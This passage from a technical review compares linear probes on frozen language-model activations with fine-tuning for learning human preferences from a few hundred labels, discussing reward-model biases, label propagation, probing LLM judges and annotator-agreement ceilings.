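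On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the verbosity head scored the chosen reply higher only 39% of the time, and the helpfulness head only 43%. The verbosity head can evidently measure verbosity, because it was right on 95% of HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity. Its 39% on HH-RLHF is low only because people often chose the less verbose reply. The helpfulness head's 43% may not be a failure either, because annotators judged some of the HH-RLHF pairs on harmlessness, and a refusal can be less harmful without being more helpful. On HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time. However, HelpSteer2 is the successor to one of ArmoRM's training datasets, so these pairs don't test the heads on unfamiliar kinds of ratings.

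The post also reports that probes fitted to ArmoRM's final-layer activations predicted whether each head's score was above its median with 74% to 92% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the heads represent real concepts. Each head's score is already a weighted sum of those activations, so probes would probably succeed on a head with random weights too.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model can also have preferences that its labels did not supply. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to look for them, called exhaustive token search. The method scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then ranks them all, so it can't miss a high-scoring one-token answer. It was applied to two reward models from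 the same developer, with the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

In the 2026 study of inherited values, Christian and colleagues applied this search to ten leading reward models, using 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, or achieving individual goals ("success", "skills"), and with communion, or relationships ("love", "friends"). For the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma ones did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

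The underlying language models differ in the same way. Gemma 2 2B gives relatively higher probability to communion words as answers about the best thing, and Llama 3.2 3B to agency words. The difference appears in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it predates any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of these two models, using identical data and settings. On 77,000 preference pairs, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data left a smaller gap, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

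The inherited difference appears in the reward scores, which is evidence that the reward models use it, although the search does not locate it in the activations. The result also suggests that with 300 labels, the base model would determine the answers to most questions the labels don't address. Christian and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA and did not test probes on frozen activations, so it is unclear how much of the base model's ranking a probe would inherit.

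### Estimates of success

A probe that seems to find preferences might instead find the model's estimate of how well it will do. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small nonlinear probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They used temporal-difference learning, which moves the prediction at each token towards the prediction at the next, and the last prediction towards the actual result. At test time the probe read only the activation at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. It remained about as accurate when limited to less than 1% of the activation's entries, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons.

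They then ablated the top 1% of these entries in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Ablating a random 1% left it at 74.6%. The model depends on these entries, but perhaps not because they encode an estimate of success. In one layer, accuracy fell to 1.2%, which looks more like general damage than a loss of confidence. A stricter comparison would ablate other entries with equally large values.

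In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) provide better evidence that a model uses such an estimate. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They ran these through Qwen3-8B and looked at the first paragraph after the player had discovered the criterion. The value axis is the average activation after the point where the paragraph satisfies the criterion, minus the average before it. For 25 criteria that they had not used to construct the axis, a randomly chosen token after that point scored higher on the axis at layers 21 and 22 than a randomly chosen earlier token more than 95% of the time.

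The same axis worked on other tasks. Activations lay further along it when Qwen3-8B expressed confidence in its answers to competition mathematics problems, and less far along just before the model abandoned a line of reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues steered the model towards high values, it backtracked less often and more often said that its answer would be correct. Steering towards low values had the opposite effects and also produced longer code with more comments. One would expect these changes if the axis represented confidence, whereas ablating Xu and colleagues' neurons only made the model worse.

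Expected success differs from human preference because success is relative to a goal, which people may not want. A model could represent that it is likely to write a persuasive case for bleaching a wool jumper, but a person who knows about wool would still prefer the other response. Preferences also vary between people, unlike the correctness of a mathematics answer.

Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 models, each to choose a particular word from a list. Training raised the share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest value on the axis from 21% to 36.2%. But the word's value rose only when it appeared in the model's own response, not when it appeared in the user's prompt. Steering the model to raise the value of an option in the prompt did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own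 course rather than how desirable the word is. A readout of expected success might therefore save labels where people mainly want correct answers, but it would do little to identify which tone or level of detail they like.

### Biases that projection can remove

If a reward model relies on a surface confound, and the confound lies along one direction, then removing that direction should correct the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models. For length, they took correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model write longer versions that were still correct. The difference between the average activations of the long and short versions, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They replace each final activation h with

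h′ = h − (p · h)p

and pass h′ to the reward head. If the head is linear with weights w, the new score is (w − (w · p)p) · h, so removing p from the activations is equivalent to removing it from the head's weights. The score changes only if the original head gave some weight to p. A change therefore shows that the reward model used the direction, and not just that a probe could decode it.

An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured long answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length. Projection reduced both biases. It lowered the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2, a broader test set not used to construct the direction.

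Fein and colleagues found two other biases that projection could reduce. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. The models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and projection significantly reduced this in three of the five. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3% with all three applied together.

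Projection can also remove useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues appended low, medium or high confidence ratings to answers and measured the correlation between the reward model's preferred rating and the answer's correctness. Projecting out directions for the three ratings raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, the directions apparently carried information about correctness as well as the bias. A half-strength projection avoided the loss.

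Sycophancy was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The models' scores also correlated weakly with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues class both problems as too complex to correct with a simple projection.

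Projection requires few human labels, because a language model can write the contrasting examples. In one test, Fein and colleagues fitted length directions on 293 prompts, then used the corrected scores to choose the best of 64 responses to other prompts. The correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on average. But someone has to suspect a bias before constructing examples of it, so a policy may still exploit unsuspected biases.

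### Does a more human-like representation help?

In an earlier experiment, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) varied the representation and measured how well a learner could then acquire human values. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness and honesty, and the researchers averaged 20 people's ratings. People also rated how similar each pair of actions was.

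The learner represented actions through a fixed table of similarities between them. Sixteen embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, each supplied one table, and four GPT models supplied others by rating pairs of actions directly. The learner predicted an action's score from the scores of similar actions it had already tried. This resembles a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, because the probe's predictions also depend on the activations only through similarities between responses, measured as dot products.

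At each of 1,000 steps, the learner chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received a slightly noisy version of that action's rating. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. Wynn and colleagues measured how closely each table matched the human one, counting only the similarities between the first 25 actions and the other 25. On nine of the ten scales, closer matches went with higher average ratings for the actions the learner chose from the second set, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.77 (0.77 for morality). The exception was difficulty, with a correlation of −0.06, perhaps because difficulty varies more from person to person.

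The correlations are based on tables from only 20 models, so their exact values are uncertain. However, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each embedding model's table towards the human one and found that the learner improved, which supports a causal interpretation. A control experiment shows that the benefit depends on what is being learned. When learning about morality, a learner with the human table chose actions with an average rating of 80.0, while one whose table compared only description lengths averaged 44.1. When the reward was description length, the length table did better (80.4 versus 70.2).

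These results are encouraging for learning from few labels, because feedback on 25 actions helped the learner choose among 25 new ones. But each rating was an average over 20 people with very little added noise, and all 50 actions came from one category of an ethics dataset. If one annotator made 25 choices between long responses, those choices would contain much less information.

### Correlates and label counts

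A direction that predicts preferences may represent something that is only correlated with them. For example, if users' suggestions are usually right, agreement with the user helps predict which response is better, so a probe fitted to such data can pick up agreement as well as correctness. Directions that seem to represent truth may have the same problem. Interventions can show which directions an existing model's output depends on, but they don't show that a new readout fitted to a few labels would find the same ones.

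Suppose one direction represents what people want, and a correlate ranks the responses the same way in 95% of pairs. Suppose also that when the two disagree, people's choices match the right direction 70% of the time. With 10,000 labels, the two disagree on about 500 pairs, and the right direction will almost certainly fit the labels better. With 300 labels, they disagree on only about 15 pairs, and the correlate fits better 5% of the time. If there are 20 such correlates, each disagreeing with the right direction on different pairs, the chance that at least one fits better is about 64%.

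A probe that succeeds with Huo and colleagues' 10,000 to 15,000 labels could fail with 300, even though the activations contain the same information. To find out how many labels are enough, researchers have to refit the probe on smaller and smaller samples and test each version on pairs not used for fitting.

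## Comparisons of probes and fine-tuning at the same number of labels

To find out whether a probe needs fewer labels than fine-tuning, researchers have to train both methods on the same labelled pairs and test them on the same held-out pairs. Two studies from 2026 do this with a few hundred labels. Which method performs better depends on the dataset, even when the number of labels is the same.

### Turning 500 labels into 50,000

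In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) want to adapt a model to a group of people who can supply only a few hundred judgments. They train a linear probe on these judgments, then use it to annotate a much larger set of unlabelled pairs.

They start from a model that has learned to follow instructions but has had no preference training. For each labelled pair, they take the last token's activation from three layers around the middle, h⁺ for the chosen response and h⁻ for the rejected one. The probe computes

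f(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

and fitting it means minimising

−Σ [log f(h⁺) + log(1 − f(h⁻))].

This loss trains the probe to classify single responses as chosen or rejected, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss compares the two responses in a pair. To label a new pair, they computed f for both responses and marked the one with the higher value as preferred. The probe was 5 to 15 points more accurate at this than at classifying a response on its own. Discarding the pairs on which the probe was least confident made the remaining labels only slightly more accurate, so they kept every pair. They then trained the model on up to 50,000 probe-labelled pairs with DPO or a similar method.

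The probe's 50,000 labels contain no human judgment beyond the original 500, so any benefit must come from structure already in the activations and from training on more text. The probe also misjudges similar pairs in similar ways, so the policy can learn the probe's mistakes as well as its correct judgments.

### A probe and a LoRA classifier on the same 500 pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif also fine-tuned a classifier with LoRA on the same 500 pairs and compared its accuracy with the probe's. Both methods used Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model.

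| Dataset | Linear probe | LoRA classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| Nectar | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The probe's accuracy on HH-RLHF has a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the difference there could easily be due to chance. The probe has a real lead on UltraFeedback but trails by ten points on Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot responses. Perhaps Nectar's better responses have features that a flexible model can learn from few examples. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the probe's errors on Nectar tended to be on pairs of responses with unequal lengths, which suggests that length matters there.

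A model may have seen a public dataset's labels during pretraining. Llama 2 came out four months before Nectar, and a probe fitted on it still reached 78.3%, so memorised labels can't explain the Nectar results.

An alternative that needs no labels is to ask the model which response is better. Qwen 3 0.6B answered at chance on all three datasets, but Gemma 3 4B got 85.0% on Nectar and 63.4% on UltraFeedback, compared with 77.7% and 62.6% for a probe on its pretrained version. AI systems labeled both datasets, so a capable model may do well because its judgments resemble theirs. On HH-RLHF, where people made the choices, none of the five models scored above 51.2% when asked, while probes reached 58% to 62%.

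### How many human labels the probe replaces

Galatolo and Beloucif fitted probes to between 10 and 1,000 labeled examples and trained a model on the labels each probe produced. An AI judge, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, compared each trained model with the model before preference training. Performance started to rise after 100 examples. The trained model won or tied about 77% of comparisons with 250 examples and 81% with 500, and increasing the number to 1,000 added little. These rates include ties, which made up 10% to 41% of the judge's verdicts in similar runs with DPO on HH-RLHF, so they overstate the improvement.

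They then compared the 500-label probe method with ordinary DPO on different numbers of HH-RLHF's own labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the model trained on the probe's labels, then the percentage won by the model trained directly on HH-RLHF's labels. The rest were ties.

| Model | Direct: 500 labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0–28.6 | 47.4–41.4 | 35.4–56.4 | 36.2–57.4 |
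| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0–37.6 | 32.8–39.2 | 29.8–56.2 | 26.2–65.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2–30.2 | 39.8–33.8 | 33.4–51.0 | 26.7–62.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8–30.4 | 36.4–30.4 | 29.8–42.8 | 27.0–59.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6–30.4 | 29.4–27.2 | 15.2–47.4 | 13.0–59.8 |

Direct training overtakes the probe method between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for four of the models, and between 500 and 1,000 for Gemma. When both methods use 500 labels, the probe method clearly leads only for Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B. The other differences are small enough to be chance, since the judge's evaluation covered only 500 prompts. By these figures, one label used to fit a probe is about as useful as two to five labels used for direct training.

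Even this may overstate the probe's advantage. Galatolo and Beloucif list the same settings for all their preference training: a single pass over the data, batches of 64 pairs, and a learning rate that rises to its full value over the first 100 steps. With 500 pairs, training would end after eight steps, at about 8% of the full learning rate. Even 5,000 pairs would give only 78 steps, compared with about 780 for the probe-labelled model. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe-labelled model's lead over the model trained on 500 labels was almost the same as its lead over the model before any preference training (42.2–29.6), which suggests that the 500 labels hardly changed the model. The other models' results suggest that their direct training did have some effect. Direct training with settings suited to small datasets might overtake the probe with fewer labels.

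The experiment also doesn't isolate the probe's advantage over fine-tuning, because a LoRA classifier could have labeled the 50,000 pairs too. On Nectar, its labels would have been more accurate than the probe's.

### When random labels do better

Galatolo and Beloucif also compared their method, still with 500 labels, to training on 50,000 of each dataset's own labels and to training on 50,000 random labels. They used five models, three datasets and four training objectives: DPO; KTO, which treats each response separately as good or bad; CPO, originally developed for translation; and IPO. The AI judge's verdicts, excluding ties, were as follows.

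| Objective | Probe labels beat original labels | Probe labels beat random labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 of 15 settings | 13 of 15 |
| CPO | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| KTO | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| IPO | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

Probe labels beat random labels in most settings with DPO, CPO and KTO, so they carry information about preferences. But nearly all their wins over the original labels come from IPO, where they usually lose to random labels.

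The IPO loss helps to explain this. Let m be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that IPO minimises (m − 1/(2β))², so every pair has the same target, 1/(2β). If the labels are random, half of them pull m towards the target and half towards its negative, so the average loss is m² + 1/(4β²). This is lowest at m = 0, the value before training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that the squared loss discourages large departures from the reference model, while DPO's loss does not.

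A model trained with IPO on random labels should therefore stay close to its starting point. The HH-RLHF results fit this. With Llama 3.2 3B, the probe-labelled model lost to the randomly labelled one by 53.8% to 28.2%, and to the starting model by a similar 49.4% to 29.4%. So in many of these settings, IPO training on meaningful labels probably made the model worse, and it did at least as much damage with the original labels as with the probe's. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels, but the comparison with random labels makes this hard to believe. Qwen 3 14B on HH-RLHF is an exception, because its probe-labelled model easily beat all three alternatives.

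Another possibility is that the AI judge was wrong. Four people made about 250 judgments across six comparisons, all on HH-RLHF. They preferred the Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO on the probe's labels to the one trained on the original labels by 76.2% to 19.0%, and to the one trained on random labels by 52.6% to 26.3%. Galatolo and Beloucif say that people and the AI judge agreed in all six comparisons, but by their own figures the judge preferred the other model in both of these. Each comparison had about 40 judgments, so the human results are imprecise, though 76.2% is too high to attribute to chance. With DPO, people and the judge agree that the original labels are much better than the probe's.

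Since DPO is sensitive to wrong labels, Galatolo and Beloucif also tried label smoothing, which builds an assumed rate of wrong labels into the loss. With Qwen 3 0.6B on HH-RLHF, the strongest smoothing reduced how often the model trained on probe labels lost to the model trained on the original labels, from 63% to 32.8%. Its win rate rose only from 17% to 24.6%, so most of the avoided defeats became ties.

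### Preferences that alignment training may erase

Learning from few labels matters most for people whose preferences existing datasets leave out. The PRISM dataset contains preferences from people in many countries, along with each person's background. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped its conversations by the users' location and age, and compared the average activation for chosen responses with the average for rejected ones. The difference between the two averages was clear in the pretrained model, but much smaller or absent after the developer's instruction and preference training. On the standard datasets, the same kind of training moved the averages up to 40% further apart. They conclude that training a model on mainstream preferences can erase its representation of other people's preferences, which would make aligned models poor judges of what those people prefer.

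This conclusion needs a more direct test, because the distance between averages is a poor predictor of probe accuracy. On the standard datasets, the averages moved up to 40% further apart, but probe accuracy mostly changed by less than three points. Comparing probe accuracy on PRISM before and after alignment would provide that test. If the conclusion is right, someone with a few hundred labels from an unusual group should fit the probe on a pretrained or instruction-tuned model rather than the finished chat model.

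Galatolo and Beloucif also tried the full method on PRISM's users aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They fitted a probe to 500 of the group's labels, used it to label about 27,000 pairs, and compared a model trained on those pairs with one trained directly on all the group's labels. The first model's responses were closer to the group's own reference responses in six of eight settings (seven according to the paper's text), and slightly less close in the two that used DPO. They measured closeness by the similarity between text embeddings, which reflects style more than preference, and nobody from the group judged the responses.

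### Different readouts of the same frozen judge

A language model acting as a judge reads a prompt with two responses and names the better one. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, found that probes on a judge's activations can be more accurate than its stated verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, study when this happens, using 50 judges and eight benchmarks.

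They read the activations just before the judge gives its verdict, so one activation can contain information about both responses. Their smaller probe uses a logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activation at an earlier layer, as though the network ended there. This gives one provisional verdict per layer, and the probe learns how to weight them. For a judge with 40 layers, the probe has 41 trainable numbers. A larger probe uses the activations themselves, compressed to 48 components. With both probes, they run each pair in both orders and average the results, which cancels any preference for the response that comes first.

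The largest gains came on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark introduced by Zeng, Yu and colleagues in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). The judges' averaged verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The larger probe reached 84.6% on the same frozen judges. After Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, the probe still reached 68.6%. With shuffled labels, it got 50.7%. The benchmark has only 319 adversarial pairs, and Mukherjee and Sitaram used five-fold cross-validation, so each probe learned from at most about 255 labels.

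A rule based only on length scores about 80% here because of how Zeng and colleagues built the benchmark. In the largest group of pairs, one response came from a weak model answering the actual instruction. The other is usually more polished, but it came from a stronger model or a person answering a similar but different instruction. Zeng and colleagues then removed the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. Judges tend to favour long responses, so in most of the remaining pairs the longer response was worse. This filtering also explains why other judges do worse than chance.

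Much of the probe's advantage over the verdict on LLMBar could therefore come from learning that shorter responses are better. The 68.6% shows that the probe can also use some signal other than the nine features. But that signal may still be a side effect of how the benchmark was built, such as a sign that a weaker model wrote the response, which any list of surface features could miss. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe fitted on LLMBar to RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 29 points below the verdict's. Probes fitted on seven of eight benchmarks and tested on the remaining one beat the verdict in only one of the eight cases.

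They also edited the judges' activations to remove a direction that represented length. This eliminated most of the judges' length bias, but the judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels no better than before. The probe's extra accuracy apparently requires labels, and removing a known bias does not replace them.

### A test for when probing helps

LLMBar is an extreme case. This table gives the average accuracy of 50 judges on each benchmark, starting with the one where length alone predicts the labels best.

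| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Verdict, both orders | Smaller probe | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
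| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

On HH-RLHF, the smaller probe beat the single-order verdict by about one point, which could be chance. Both probes did worse than averaging the verdict over both orders. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes did better on this dataset, perhaps because they read each response separately. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* used 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs for training to reach its 61.5%, which is no higher than Galatolo and Beloucif's probe on Llama 3.2 3B. The models differ, but this suggests that a linear probe gains little from more labels on this dataset.

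Mukherjee and Sitaram call the accuracy of the length-only classifier the surface-confound score. Computing it requires a small labelled sample but no activations. Across the eight benchmarks, its rank correlation with the smaller probe's gain over the verdict was 0.90, and it stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when they left out any one benchmark. A ten-point higher score was associated with about five points more gain. As a rule of thumb, they suggest reading the activations when the score is above about 75%, and otherwise averaging the verdict over both orders of the responses. They also tested judges that rate one response at a time, and so can't favour the longer of two responses. As they had predicted, probes gave no advantage over these judges.

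The score is useful for repairing a judge, but when learning people's preferences, a high score means a probe may mostly measure length. On RewardBench 2, length alone does better than both probes. With the surface features removed, a probe was only 8.6 points more accurate than with shuffled labels. Someone whose 300 labels have such a high score should collect pairs of similar length before fitting anything.

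### Two comparisons with fine-tuning

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the smaller probe with fine-tuning in two experiments, which had opposite results.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 3,349 | 256 |
| Judges | one (24 billion parameters) | four |
| Benchmarks | four | three |
| Accuracy of the original judge | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 75.3% | 63.4% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 65.9% | 72.4% |

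The probe was more accurate than fine-tuning when there were more labels and less accurate when there were fewer, the opposite of what one would expect if labels were the main constraint on fine-tuning. How Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned probably matters more. In the full fine-tuning experiment, they trained the judge to write its verdict as text, using default settings without searching for better ones. The share of its outputs that followed the expected format rose from 0.3% to 100%, but its accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark, dropped from 71.6% to 56.9%. On the other three benchmarks together, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 71.5%, while the probe reached 78.1%. Mukherjee and Sitaram say a well-tuned version might avoid the drop, and they don't claim probes beat fine-tuning in general.

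In the LoRA experiment, most of the gain for both methods came on LLMBar, where the verdict scored 43.7%, the probe 77.4% and LoRA 88.1%. On JudgeBench, neither method beat the verdict. On PKU-SafeRLHF, LoRA raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.3%, while the probe lowered it to 59.2%. Length predicts almost nothing on PKU-SafeRLHF, so LoRA's gain there is strong evidence that 256 labels can be enough for fine-tuning. Its gain on LLMBar is weaker evidence, because LoRA can learn to prefer short responses too. The experiment used the smaller probe. The larger one was more accurate on seven of the eight benchmarks, so it might have narrowed the gap with LoRA.

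Regardless of its accuracy, the probe doesn't change the judge's weights, so it can't damage the judge's other abilities. It also takes up less space, at 164 bytes instead of 94 gigabytes for the 24-billion-parameter judge.

With 256 labels per benchmark, the probe also beat some simple ways of improving a judge's output. Across six judges and four benchmarks, it averaged 68.2%, compared with 61.7% for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position, and 58.1% for a majority vote over five verdicts. The whole advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2; on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, the probe matched these methods or did slightly worse.

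### Training on a judge's labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram, like Galatolo and Beloucif, used probe labels for preference training. They gave the same pairs three sets of labels, from a judge's verdicts, a probe on that judge, and humans, and trained small policies on each set with DPO. They then measured how often each policy's rankings of held-out pairs matched the human labels.

| Benchmark, judge and policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
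|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B, 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B, 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B, 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 9B, 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B, 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

Policies trained on probe labels scored higher than those trained on verdict labels in every row, although a second run of the last setting found no difference. But the length-only rule scores about 80% on LLMBar and 96% on RewardBench 2, and none of the probe-labelled policies beats it. They may have learned little more than which length to prefer. The test also doesn't measure whether the policies write better responses, which Galatolo and Beloucif tried to measure.

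### Annotator agreement is not a ceiling

Galatolo and Beloucif argue that their 58% to 62% on HH-RLHF is close to the best possible, because annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. That would leave little for fine-tuning or more labels to gain. However, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports the 63% as the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled the data, not between two crowdworkers.

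A model can match crowdworkers' labels more often than crowdworkers agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair, each annotator independently picks the more popular response 75.5% of the time. Two annotators then agree 0.755² + 0.245² = 63% of the time. A model that always picks the more popular response would match a given annotator 75.5% of the time, because only the annotator's choice is noisy. The ceiling on a model's accuracy would be as low as 63% only in the extreme case where annotators are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest. For annotators drawn from one population, 63% agreement puts the ceiling between 63% and 75.5%.

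In simulations, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*) found that a suitable model can agree with annotators more than the annotators agree with each other, especially when the annotators are noisy. This also happens on real data. On MT-Bench, Mukherjee and Sitaram's larger probe reached 75.6%, while people agreed with each other 64.6% of the time. On HH-RLHF, *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% for a linear reward model, which is above the supposed limit set by agreement between annotators, and 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

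Low agreement shows that the labels are noisy, which makes it harder to tell methods apart. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when labels are only 60% certain, experts and non-experts can both score about 60%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) also emphasises that matching the labels is different from being right.

### Choosing with a few hundred labels

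One would expect probes to do best with the fewest labels and fine-tuning to catch up as labels accumulate. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) finds roughly this pattern in sorting texts into categories. Methods with little or no fine-tuning lead when there are only two or three examples per category, but their lead shrinks or reverses as examples are added. The number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes them differs between datasets, and the number of categories doesn't explain the difference. On some preference datasets, a few hundred pairs may already be enough for fine-tuning to overtake probes, as they apparently are on Nectar and PKU-SafeRLHF.

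A probe is the better choice if the frozen activations already separate good responses from bad ones and the labels are too noisy for a flexible model to learn much else from them. UltraFeedback seems to be such a case. A probe also makes sense if there are many unlabelled pairs, or if fine-tuning could damage the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning is better if the activations barely separate the responses but the labels are consistent enough for the model to learn the distinction. Some methods regularise the hidden states during fine-tuning to get some of the benefits of both.

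One can fit both a probe and a fine-tuned model and compare them by cross-validation on the labelled pairs. With 500 pairs, if the two methods disagree on 40% of them, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.8 points. That is precise enough to detect a ten-point gap like the one on Nectar, but not a one-point gap like the one on HH-RLHF. When the gap is that small, the probe's lower compute requirement is a good enough reason to choose it. A length-only classifier fitted to the same labels is a useful baseline, because a probe or fine-tuned model that can't beat it has probably learned nothing more than length.

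## Experiments with other small readouts and with better use of each label

A linear probe on the last token's activation is the simplest readout of a frozen model. Researchers have also built readouts that score every token, or that edit the activations and then use the model's ordinary output as the score. Others keep the readout simple and try to learn more from each label. In several of these studies, the readout predicts whether an answer is correct, not which answer a person prefers. Correctness is easier to define, and a program can often check it, so labeling takes almost no human effort.

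### Choosing among a model's own answers

*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear probe to choose among a frozen model's answers. The model writes k candidates, and the probe computes a score Q for each from the model's activation at one layer. The method then samples one candidate with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). Li and colleagues prove that as k grows, this approaches the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. One can therefore optimise against a probe without training the model, but every answer requires generating k times as much text.

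The main target is correctness. The probe was trained on about 200 answers to each of 464 programming problems, with test cases labeling each answer right or wrong. Code-LLaMA-7B solved 29% of new problems with one randomly sampled answer, and 38% when it always wrote the most probable next token. It solved 46% when the best probe chose among 48 answers, compared with 34% when a LoRA reward model chose. Fine-tuning the model on its correct answers gave 42%. A probe trained on 50 problems still reached about 40%, though those problems supplied about 10,000 automatic labels.

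The choice of loss made a large difference. Probes trained to predict whether each answer was correct reached 38% to 40%, while the 46% came from a loss that compares answers to the same problem. If a model always solved half of the problems and never solved the rest, a readout that detected only a problem's difficulty would predict correctness perfectly but would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same problem. Li and colleagues found that the probes trained to predict correctness depended more on the problem's difficulty. Their results also got slightly worse as k increased, while those of the probe trained to compare answers kept improving.

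They then tested the probe on human preferences, using LLaMA-7B and three public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the responses people preferred in the data. The starting model won 37.9% of the time, DPO 45.0%, and KTO, the strongest fine-tuning method, 51.5%. The probe won 50.1% of the time when it picked the best of 48 responses, and 55.0% when the KTO model wrote those responses. This is a good result for a probe that takes seconds to train, but the fine-tuned models wrote only one response each, so part of the probe's advantage over DPO could come from the extra sampling.

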